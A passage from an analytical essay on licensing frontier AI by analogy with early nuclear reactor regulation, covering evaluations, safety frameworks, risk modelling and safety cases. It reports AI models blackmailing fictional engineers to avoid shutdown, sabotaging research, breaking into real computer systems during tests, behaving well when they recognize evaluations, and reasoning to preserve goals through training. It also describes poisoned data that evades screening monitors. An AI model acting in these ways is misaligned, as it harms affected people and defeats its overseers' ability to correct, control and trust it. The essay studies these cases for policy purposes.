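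The calculation holds only if the tests are like a random sample of real use and the model behaves the same way in both. Developers cannot write tests for uses they have not thought of. Models can also recognize tests. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior in evaluations by its developer, Anthropic, because it recognized them as tests.

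A model can recognize a test without saying so. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. The researchers used it on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model appeared to believe it was being evaluated but did not say so. Such a model's test score is poor evidence that it will behave as well in real use, although it might.

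### Training that carries over, and training that does not

The best recent evidence on how alignment training carries over to new situations comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). In an earlier study, models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov's team gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three such scenarios, involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. A token in the table is a word or part of a word.

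| Extra training | Amount, in tokens | Misaligned behavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22 percent |
| Examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the tests | 30 million | 15 percent |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | About 30 million | About 3 percent |
| A larger set of those examples | 85 million | About 1 percent |
| Examples of an AI advising people on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1 percent |

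The last result was the most encouraging. In those training examples, a person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, but the training carried over to tests in which the AI itself faced the dilemma and could act. This version of the model also did best on a broader automated audit.

Training models on cases like those in alignment tests reduced misbehavior on the tests but not on separate audits. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such cases, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. A regulator that published a fixed alignment test would encourage companies to train for it in this way.

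Inspecting the training data would not solve the problem either. As the last step in preparing the advice examples, a Claude model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate of misaligned behavior was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent. Both sets contained sensible advice, and an inspector might not have seen an important difference between them.

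Such success is not typical. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, Lindsey (2026) said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. A regulator would want to know how often training fails to generalize, but any figure would depend on which new situations the researchers chose to count.

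The evidence is more hopeful for faults that researchers can already define and measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But Anthropic cautions that such tests are only proxies for real misalignment, and that nobody checked whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks. The method also needs a test for each fault, so it cannot correct faults that nobody has noticed.

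### Screened data and written reasoning

Developers also screen training data for harmful material. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this defense by asking a Claude model for training examples that would misalign a small research model without being flagged by a monitor like Anthropic's own. The Claude model could practice against the monitor and succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by hiding the misaligned behavior in fiction and role-play.

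The contest was deliberately one-sided. Screening is one of several defenses, and nobody deployed the resulting models. The experiment shows that data can pass a screen and still cause misalignment, but it doesn't show how likely this is when nobody is trying to cause it.

Another safeguard is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, by the safety lab Apollo Research (2026), reports that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasoned without prompting about how its actions during training would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to preserve them. A developer could then see good behavior throughout training even though the model's goals had barely changed.

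Written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. His team is working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly. A regulator that relied on written reasoning could lose some of its evidence when a company released a more capable model.

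### Break-ins during security tests

The strongest evidence of misalignment in 2026 came from accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. One outside partner built all four tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released models. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

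A mistaken belief that they were in a simulation could excuse some of the models' behavior, since breaking into a simulated system harms nobody. Anthropic nevertheless judged the behavior misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment faults: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

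A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, is not explained by the configuration error. Its testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent) and took actions that affected real people and organizations. With so few runs, the true rate under the same conditions could be from about 11 to 35 percent. The rate would not apply to ordinary use, since the testers had again switched off the safeguards against hacking.

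Anthropic had trouble finding its own incidents. Its first search covered about 141,000 test transcripts and found three, but missed some tests that also had internet access. In August it found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious.

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts would be a misleading accident rate, because in most of those transcripts the model had no chance to enter a real system. A useful rate would include only the runs in which it could have done so. The large search makes it less likely that Anthropic has overlooked many similar incidents, but it cannot show how the models would behave with more opportunities.

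Researchers have also found models misbehaving outside hacking tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code and helped with fraud while working as agents in staged high-stakes situations.

### Company frameworks and early warnings

AI companies write most of the rules that apply this evidence. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI developers promised to manage severe risks from their models, and companies have since published safety frameworks. A framework sets capability thresholds, such as the ability to meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon, and states what the company will do when a model reaches one. The company may, for example, tighten security or delay a release. The thresholds mostly concern what a model can do, which is easier to test than what it will do, although a model can also hide its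 abilities.

Some companies set an early-warning threshold below the dangerous level to give themselves time to react. The gap between the two has to cover the progress a model could make before the next test and while the company adds safeguards, plus any error in the test:

gap = g × (t + s) + e

Here g is the monthly rise in the test score, t the months between tests, s the months needed to add safeguards, and e the possible error in the score. In an invented example where g is 4 points, t is three months, s is two months and e is 5 points, the gap must be 25 points. If g doubles to 8 points, the gap must be 45 points.

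A test can no longer measure progress once models score close to the maximum. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's assessment, notes that this had happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research. The worry is that AI could speed up research, including AI research, faster than safeguards can follow. Anthropic kept its rating of this risk at "low", but with less confidence than before.

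In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both can be true because a warning is supposed to come before the danger. The second finding still exposes a weakness, because a company can use the time between the warning and the danger only if it recognizes that it has crossed the threshold.

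#### How Anthropic argues that misalignment is unlikely

In the same assessment, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives the reasoning as a series of claims, much like a safety case. One claim is that severe misalignment, unknown to the company and affecting a model's behavior everywhere, is "very unlikely". Four claims support this one, and they cover experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to cause misalignment, the training of the current models, and an assessment of their alignment. The company rates such misalignment as "unlikely" on two of these grounds and only "somewhat unlikely" on the other two.

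Four moderately strong claims can together make a strong argument if they are at least partly independent. But a model that recognized tests and behaved well in them could weaken the evidence from both the record of earlier models and the assessment of current ones. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument, along with possible sudden changes in abilities or tendencies as models grow. A reviewer would have to judge how far one undetected fault would undermine all four claims.

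#### Who checks the argument

Outside reviewers have sometimes disagreed with the company. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 edition, METR said that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR had extensive access to private data for the November review.

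The review of the misalignment argument was more limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any part of the review. It did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expected different terms for future reviews.

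METR has also reviewed several companies together. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from the AI agents that companies use internally, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. These reviews have given outsiders information they could not otherwise get, but a reviewer without legal powers depends on the company's cooperation.

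### What governments ask for

The European Union has the most detailed requirements on risk assessment. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI supplements the EU AI Act. Companies that sign the code agree to use "state of the art" methods to estimate and model the "systemic" risks of their most advanced models. But Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the code does not define "state of the art" methods and that experts do not agree on which methods qualify. Two companies could therefore follow the code with very different methods and reach results that nobody can compare.

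California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish their safety measures and assess catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to disclose safety frameworks and report serious incidents. These laws make more evidence public, but Jackson and colleagues find that the current rules largely let companies decide how to assess risks.

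The federal government has more direct influence over releases. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly imposed no licensing requirement. On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

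Early access is useful because an outside tester may find a problem quickly. The UK institute's 43 runs were enough to reveal serious misconduct. But a company also needs to know what results would stop a release, and the public needs a way to judge whether the government applies the same standard to everyone. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the administration was still withholding information about the framework in early November.

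International commitments are weaker. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) describes a declaration that six countries and ten companies signed on November 9. The signers, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to support outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

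### Margins in time

A developer can also leave a margin of time by waiting longer than its schedule requires before taking the next step. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two such delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The company would postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the postponement, and smaller-scale research would continue. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

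The first delay, of six weeks, may do little to postpone dangerous capabilities. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled it in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) and estimated that it would postpone them by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay. Research that continues during the delay probably makes up some of the lost time, and a pause at one company does not stop the others.

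Six weeks could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses them to correct a known weakness before training begins. The forecast of when capabilities will arrive does not measure that benefit, which depends on the work Anthropic completes.

The 14-day wait gives staff time to examine a new model before it helps develop the next one. Two weeks is long enough to run many automated tests, but it may be too short to notice misconduct that nobody is looking for. Anthropic took about seven months to find the break-in of January 2026. The wait would be a stronger safeguard if the company had to complete specified checks before the 14 days ended, and extended the wait whenever the results were unclear.

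### Likelihoods in bands

Some researchers want to replace words such as "unlikely" with numbers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from the methods that reactor analysts have used since the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 and explains why they do not transfer directly to AI. An analyst can divide a power plant into parts with known failure rates, but nobody can do the same with a neural network. The network's behavior can also change with further training, and it may fail in ways that no analyst has listed.

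Their assessors therefore begin with a model's abilities, knowledge and access to tools, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They also work backward from possible harms to the abilities they would require. They assign each path a likelihood band and a severity band, each roughly a factor of ten wide, and record the evidence and assumptions behind the choice. A tool combines the results into a report card.

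Giving a band is more honest than giving a precise figure that nobody can support, but bands widen quickly when an analyst combines them. In an invented example, a harmful event requires three steps, each with a 1 to 10 percent chance once the previous step has happened. The chance of all three is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. If the event would kill between 100 and 1,000 people, the expected number of deaths is between 0.0001 and 1. The upper figure is 10,000 times the lower one, even though each input spans only a factor of ten.

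### Where the probabilities come from

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts on how to model the risks of AI. Risk modelers have three main sources of numbers, and each has gaps. Benchmark tests can show that a model has an ability, but not how often people will use that ability to cause harm. Records of past incidents seldom show what part AI played, and companies may not report their failures. Experts can estimate what is missing, but they also need evidence for their estimates.

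One leading proposal breaks a risk into scenarios. For a cyberattack, analysts estimate how often attackers try, how likely they are to succeed at each step, and how much damage they do. They take a baseline from attacks without AI, then ask experts to give a range for how much a model with a given benchmark score would change each number. A computer draws thousands of values from these ranges to produce a range for yearly damage. The baseline will become harder to establish as more attackers use AI.

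Another proposal uses a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows how the probability of each event depends on others. This lets analysts include defenses and causes that affect several steps, and revise the result when they get new evidence. But the number of probabilities they must supply can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

Most existing risk models avoid that work by assuming that the steps are independent. Suppose an attack has five steps and an AI model has a 50 percent chance of being able to help with each. If the chances are independent, the chance that it can help with all five is about 3 percent. If the same underlying skill determines all five, the chance is 50 percent. The second assumption is extreme, but Jackson and colleagues think that AI abilities tend to rise together. Measuring the connections is laborious because the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10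 for five quantities to 45 for ten.

Some researchers simulate the experts with AI models because human experts are scarce and expensive. This is convenient for estimating thousands of small steps, but the simulated experts may share the faults of the systems whose risk they assess.

The estimates leave out any scenario that the analysts did not choose, and this is their largest omission. The workshop's participants concluded that many current estimates are in effect lower bounds on the total risk. The problem is worst for loss of control, where an AI system escapes human oversight, because there are no past cases. Researchers cannot check the estimates against the catastrophes they describe, because those have not happened. They can test only parts of a risk model, for example by running an experiment to measure how much an AI model helps novice hackers.

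A lower bound on risk can still help a regulator compare two safeguards, if the same one works better under several different risk models. It can also justify refusing a release if the risk analysts have counted is already too high. It cannot justify an approval, because that requires an upper bound on the risk, including the scenarios analysts left out.

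## Which parts of early reactor licensing fit AI

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had no upper bound on the probability of a reactor accident, so it tried to put one on the damage. It used a postulated worst accident, pessimistic assumptions, isolation, independent layers of protection, conditional permits and outside review. Each of these helped in some of the eight reactor cases and fell short in others.

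| Element | Where it helped | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Postulated worst accident | Teller's committee made designers look for hazards before they built anything | The Reactor Safety Study found that small leaks and human errors mattered more than the largest pipe break |
| Pessimistic assumptions | The 1962 method predicted about 13,000 times as much iodine-131 as escaped at Three Mile Island | The same method assumed that the containment would hold, which the AEC's advisers doubted by 1966 |
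| Isolation | It kept towns away from the Hanford reactors, which nobody could make foolproof | Hanford outgrew its formula, and companies later substituted safety equipment for distance |
| Independent layers | The containment at Three Mile Island did most of its job after half the core melted | One manufacturing defect disabled every shutdown relay at Kahl |
| Conditional permits | The Fermi reactor was still below full power when some of its fuel melted | The AEC let companies build while questions about the Fermi design and emergency cooling were open |
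| Outside review | The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) recognized the meltdown problem in 1966 | The AEC withheld the committee's letter on Fermi and Brookhaven's updated damage estimates |

### Worst accidents and pessimistic assumptions

An AI developer postulates a worst accident when it asks whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape the company's control. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes an "inability argument," in which the developer uses tests of dangerous abilities to argue that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe even if it tries. The developer doesn't need to know how likely the model is to misbehave, much as reviewers of early reactors assumed a broken pipe without asking how often pipes broke. The argument doesn't work for a model that could do serious harm.

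Reactor designers could also keep their list of accidents fairly short, because a large release required melted fuel and engineers knew most of the ways fuel could melt. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains why a similar list would not work for AI. A general-purpose model has too many uses and may gain abilities that nobody predicted. Nobody can stage a real loss of control to see what happens. The model may also find ways around its safety rules. This last problem is the largest difference from reactors, because a pipe does not adapt to the precautions against leaks.

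An incomplete list of accidents can still expose a bad design. The AEC's list left out the sequence of failures at Three Mile Island, but the emergency pumps that designers had installed for other accidents would have kept the core covered if the operators had left them on. A regulator could test AI models against a list of accidents and reject those that fail, without treating a pass as proof of safety.

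Buhl and colleagues also sketch a pessimistic margin for abilities discovered after a model's release. In their example, the developer allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and supporting software, and for further training that uses more than a tenth of the pretraining computation. Once progress uses up the margin, the developer must prepare a new safety argument.

Testers of AI have a harder time than reactor engineers did in knowing which test conditions are pessimistic. In the 1962 calculation, a slower wind or a leakier building always raised the dose, so engineers knew which way to err. Making an AI scenario more extreme may also make it less realistic. If the model detects the test and behaves well for that reason, the harsher scenario gives weaker evidence than a mild one would.

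### Isolation and independent layers

Distance gave people some protection even from accidents that nobody had analyzed. Its nearest AI equivalent is a data center with no connection to outside networks. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the stricter measures that some future systems may need. A remote reactor could still supply electricity through a transmission line, but a model without outside connections cannot serve the public. Network isolation, unlike distance, also depends on people configuring it correctly. In the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, a configuration error gave models internet access that they had been told they did not have.

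Ee and colleagues illustrate the need for several layers of protection with a 1961 accident in which an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb had four separate safety mechanisms, but the accident disabled three of them. The fall disengaged one and the breakup of the aircraft made two others ineffective, which left a single switch to prevent the explosion.

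AI developers also use layers of protection, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its actions, and restricting who can use it. Ee and colleagues recommend the reactor industry's principles of independence, diversity and redundancy, but warn against copying its specific measures. A second diesel generator may start when the first does not, but a second copy of a model has all the faults of the first, and a monitor from the same developer may share some of them. Reactors also come in a few well-understood designs, while AI systems change quickly and must withstand people searching for weaknesses.

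For these reasons Ee and colleagues prefer cybersecurity as a guide. They suggest that companies check their defenses in three ways: by the safety functions an organization must perform, by the stages of a model's development, and by the methods attackers use. This makes sense for security, where defenders have long experience of attacks. It helps less with misalignment, because nobody has a comparable catalog of the ways a capable model might pursue the wrong goals.

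Ee and colleagues also point out that operators can return a reactor to a safe state by shutting it down. A reactor still needs cooling for a long time afterward, whereas a model needs nothing similar once a company has turned off every copy. But if someone else has a copy, the company can't turn that one off, which makes AI harder to shut down than a reactor.

### Conditional permits and outside reviewers

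The two-step reactor license could be adapted to AI by requiring one permit to train a model and another to release it. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) argued for licensing throughout the life of an AI system. At the Fermi plant, the main safety finding could wait until the second step because an unfinished reactor could not expose anyone to radiation. A partly trained model, however, may already be dangerous. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) stresses that the risks begin during development, when a model might escape control or someone might steal it. A company may also use a model internally for months before releasing it. The training permit would therefore need its own safety finding, whereas the Supreme Court did not require a full one for the Fermi construction permit.

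Money already spent would create much the same pressure in AI. A company that had finished an expensive training run would want to use the model, and a regulator that had approved the run would not want to explain why the money was wasted.

Reactor operators also raised the power in stages, and AI companies can release a model to a few users first. This limits how many people can misuse the model and gives the company time to notice faults. But a reactor at a tenth of full power has much less heat to remove, whereas limiting the number of users doesn't make a model less capable.

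Outside review is the easiest element to transfer, because it does not depend on the physics of reactors. It is weaker in AI, though, because reviewers can check less on their own. The AEC's staff could redo an applicant's calculation from the drawings, the power level and weather data. Someone reviewing an AI model cannot calculate how it will behave, even with a complete copy, and needs the company's computers, records and cooperation to test it.

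A reviewer can follow every procedure and still miss the danger. Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that, before the Fukushima accident, Japanese officials and companies complied with formal rules while practicing "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. A regulator can also lose its independence. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* criticizes 2025 executive orders that put the commission under White House oversight and shortened its licensing reviews.

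### An application to train a large model

No international body licenses the training of frontier AI models. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would be a poor precedent for one, because it publishes safety standards while national regulators license reactors. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal from 1946, is a closer precedent. It would have given an international organization control of nuclear raw materials and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports one analyst's conclusion that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

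The company in this example plans to use 200,000 chips in one data center for about 145 days, or 12.5 million seconds. Each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so the run would take

200,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 12.5 million = 10^27 operations

All of these figures are invented. The total is 100 times the threshold of 10^25 operations above which the European Union's AI Act presumes a model has "high impact capabilities". The body asks the company to follow the logic of the AEC's 1962 siting calculation, which started from a reactor's power and worked out a neighbor's radiation dose.

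| Entry for a 1,500-megawatt reactor | Nearest entry for the training run | What the body could write down |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal power: 1,500 megawatts | Amount of computation | 10^27 operations |
| Radioactive inventory: 37.7 million curies of iodine-131 | Total harm the finished model could do | No figure |
| Release fraction: 50 percent | Share of the model's ability that it turns to harm | 100 percent, by assumption |
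| Leak rate: 0.1 percent of the building's air a day | What gets out of the data center | A limit on data, but not on harm |
| Distance: 13.3 miles | Separation from outside people and computers | A description of the barriers, with no formula for their effect |
| Reference dose: 300 rem to the thyroid | Harm the body would tolerate in the assumed accident | A political choice, with no agreed unit |

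The amount of computation is the best measure to use for AI, because inspectors could count the chips and measure the electricity they use. Hatz cites work by Mauricio Baker suggesting that if inspectors concentrate on this hardware, they might be able to verify an AI agreement about as well as they have verified nuclear agreements.

The inventory step of the calculation cannot be applied to AI, because nobody has a figure for how much harmful ability a given amount of computation produces. The AEC multiplied a reactor's power by 25,100 curies of iodine-131 per megawatt, and fission produces roughly the same amount today. A corresponding figure for AI would change as training methods improved. Ee and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that the computation needed for a given result in image recognition was falling by a factor of 2.5 each year. If training a frontier model followed the same trend,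 an ability that required 10^27 operations in one year would need only about 10^25 five years later.

The number of copies of a model that a data center can run at once is a partial counterpart to a reactor's inventory of radioactive material. If each chip can run five copies of the finished model, a data center with 200,000 chips can run a million. More efficient software might raise that number, so it is not a firm limit. It also doesn't measure what each copy can do, and a million copies that can only summarize documents are less dangerous than one that can break into power grids.

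For the release fraction, the body can assume that the model uses all of its abilities to cause harm. This is no less rigorous than the 1962 calculation, which used release fractions that were conservative to an unknown degree. But the inventory, meaning the model's abilities, is still unknown, so the body can't tell from this assumption how much harm the model could do.

The leak rate looks more promising because limiting it would be a useful defense against theft, but the amount of data that escapes is a poor measure of the harm it can do. If the body limited outgoing data from a two-terabyte model to 0.1 percent of the model's size per day, or two gigabytes, the model would need 1,000 days to send out a complete copy of itself and could send less than 15 percent during the training run. But the same limit would let out 2,000 one-megabyte attack programs a day, and a single one might do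 great damage.

Radioactive iodine also becomes less concentrated as it spreads, and it loses half its radioactivity every eight days. In the 1962 calculation, the cloud's concentration was about 59 times lower at 13.3 miles than at 0.88 miles. A stolen model works just as well on the other side of the world, and the thief can copy it without limit. The model may become less dangerous as defenses improve, but nobody knows how quickly.

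The reference dose is missing for a different reason. Researchers have proposed numbers, but most of them limit the probability of an accident, while the AEC assumed an accident would happen and limited the harm from it. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) suggests, as an illustration, that the risk of widespread loss of control should be below 1 in 100,000, but gives no period. If this limit applied to each model and companies trained 50 such models a year, the combined risk could reach 1 in 2,000 a year. If it were an annual limit for the whole world, the risk from each of the 50 models would have to be below 1 in 5 million. Buhl and colleagues give a more specific example, which limits the chance that a system kills at least 1,000 people to 1 in 10 million a year. By the 3/n calculation, confirming that rate from experience would take 30 million years of operation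 without such an event.

The body therefore could not complete the calculation for a highly capable model. It could complete a simpler one for a weak model, if good tests showed that even a million hostile copies could not do much harm. But the company is asking for permission before the model exists, so there is nothing to test yet. The body could approve the training run in stages, stopping it at set points to test the unfinished model, but each approval would cover only the abilities found so far.

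The AEC did not have to understand everything inside a reactor. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, note that operators can keep a core within safe limits by watching a few flows, temperatures, pressures and levels of nuclear activity. They recommend similar outside checks, or guards, for systems whose inner workings are poorly understood. Guards could work well for an AI system with a narrow job, such as one that may only adjust a thermostat between two temperatures. For a general-purpose model, nobody knows which few measurements would be enough. Bloomfield and Rushby write that engineers can seldom show how learned behavior will work in every circumstance.

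### Making the developer prove safety

If the regulator cannot complete the calculation, the outcome depends on who has to prove what. Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2024), in *When Code Isn't Law*, start from the fact that nobody can directly analyze a deep-learning system or audit it against regulations. They still want one expert authority with the power to license systems and intervene quickly. Developers would have to disclose their training data and formally verify how their systems behave. Until such verification is possible, they argue that policymakers should contain the risks from today's opaque models and support research on designs that developers could prove safe.

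Wasil and colleagues put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that they keep each major risk below a limit set by the regulator. The evidence would come from a model's behavior, its internal workings and how it was trained. In one proposed test for deception, testers mix an unknown number of deliberately deceptive models into a group of, say, 100 that all behave alike, and the developer has to find the deceptive ones by examining the models' internals. If the developer found all of 30 deceptive models, the 3/n calculation would give 95 percent confidence that the method misses no more than about one in ten models made deceptive in the same way. The method might do worse on models that became deceptive by accident, because the testers' models might share telltale features.

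The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is poor. A poorly understood model goes ahead if the regulator has to prove danger, but waits if the developer has to prove safety. Reactor applicants formally had the burden from the beginning, but the "reasonable assurance" standard was loose enough for the AEC to approve the Fermi permit after its own advisers had said they could not give assurance.

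The NRC's numerical safety goals are weaker precedents than some advocates suggest. Wasil and colleagues cite them as limits that plants must meet, although no license depended on meeting them. *Taking control* (2023) misstates the cancer goal as a 0.1 percent chance of increasing the cancer risk of people near a reactor. The actual goal was 0.1 percent of the cancer risk people already faced, or about 1 in 500,000 a year. A probability of 0.1 percent would be 500 times larger.

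Touzet and colleagues compare how nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations manage risk. All five combine fixed tests with probability estimates, in different proportions. An airliner must be able to keep climbing if an engine fails at the worst point of takeoff, however unlikely that is. The US Navy's submarine safety program certifies boats only on evidence that others can verify, so it leaves probability estimates out of certification.

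They want AI regulators to combine the two methods too, and argue that the probability of the most severe harms "must" be zero, which developers would have to prove. Reactor regulators never achieved this, since their fixed tests always left some accidents beyond the design basis. Nobody can yet prove this for a frontier model, as Touzet and colleagues recognize when they call for research on verifiable designs. In the meantime, a regulator could apply fixed tests to a model's surroundings, such as its network connections and the controls on who can copy it.

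The main alternative to the nuclear comparison is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs based on trials. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell 2024) examines whether approval after required experiments would suit frontier AI. It concludes that a simple version would not, because the product is hard to define, the possible harms are deeply uncertain, and the risks may spread from one place to another. The problem of defining the product matters for reactor-style licensing too. A reactor license covers a particular machine at a particular site, whereas a developer can change a model after approval by training it further or giving it new tools.

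Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many did not depend on a close resemblance between the two. Some borrowed concepts, such as deterrence. Others showed what would fail, or used bold proposals from the 1940s to widen the range of ideas that people take seriously. Even a poor match can be informative. Critics of an "IAEA for AI", for example, have pointed out that inspectors can track uranium more easily than software and that private companies lead AI development.

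Hatz finds the works on domestic safety regulation fairly optimistic about building on proven frameworks. The reactor cases support a more cautious view, because the reactor framework took several decades to become reliable. During that time, regulators missed important accidents and learned from events that happened to do little harm, an opportunity an AI regulator might not get.

### Safety cases and their critics

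Many proposals would have developers make their argument in a safety case. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: the conditions in which the system will operate, the safety objectives it must meet, the evidence, and the argument connecting the evidence to the objectives. A reviewer should assume the system is unsafe unless the argument is convincing. The AEC's hazards report was similar in some ways, since the applicant wrote it and had to explain why the plant would protect the public. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965.

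For AI, the main advantage of a written argument is that the developer can adapt it to a new kind of model, when a fixed checklist may already be out of date. Reviewers can also challenge the argument's claims. If the developer claims that a model cannot help make a weapon, a reviewer can ask whether the tests covered every step of making one and whether the model performed as well as it could.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. They also say that nobody yet knows how to make a reliable case for systems with much more dangerous abilities. A good format cannot supply missing evidence, and readers of a long, orderly document might not notice that evidence is missing.

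Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, want to keep safety cases but think AI researchers have adopted the name without enough of the method. In most AI safety cases, the argument is that a model is safe to release because tests found no serious problem. In established industries, engineers build the case from the start of design and maintain it until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe because of decisions made throughout development, and that testing is only one part of the argument. Advocates justify AI safety cases by their use in other industries, so leaving out those industries' methods weakens the justification.

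They also warn of "paper safety", in which a company writes the document to approve a decision it has already made. They report a related criticism from AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

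The reactor histories support this point. At Fermi, the builders added the zirconium three years after the AEC had approved construction. At Salem, poor maintenance disabled breakers that met the single-failure criterion on paper. A safety case that ended with the permit would have missed both problems. A full history of an AI model's development would also be valuable, since small differences in training data can change its behavior.

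Even with such a history, AI developers would understand their systems less well than aircraft engineers do. An aircraft engineer can usually explain why a stronger fan blade is more likely to survive a bird strike. An AI developer may know that one set of training data worked better than another without knowing why, or whether it will work on the next model. Until that changes, even a case covering a model's whole life will depend heavily on tests.

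### Whether the margins would be arbitrary

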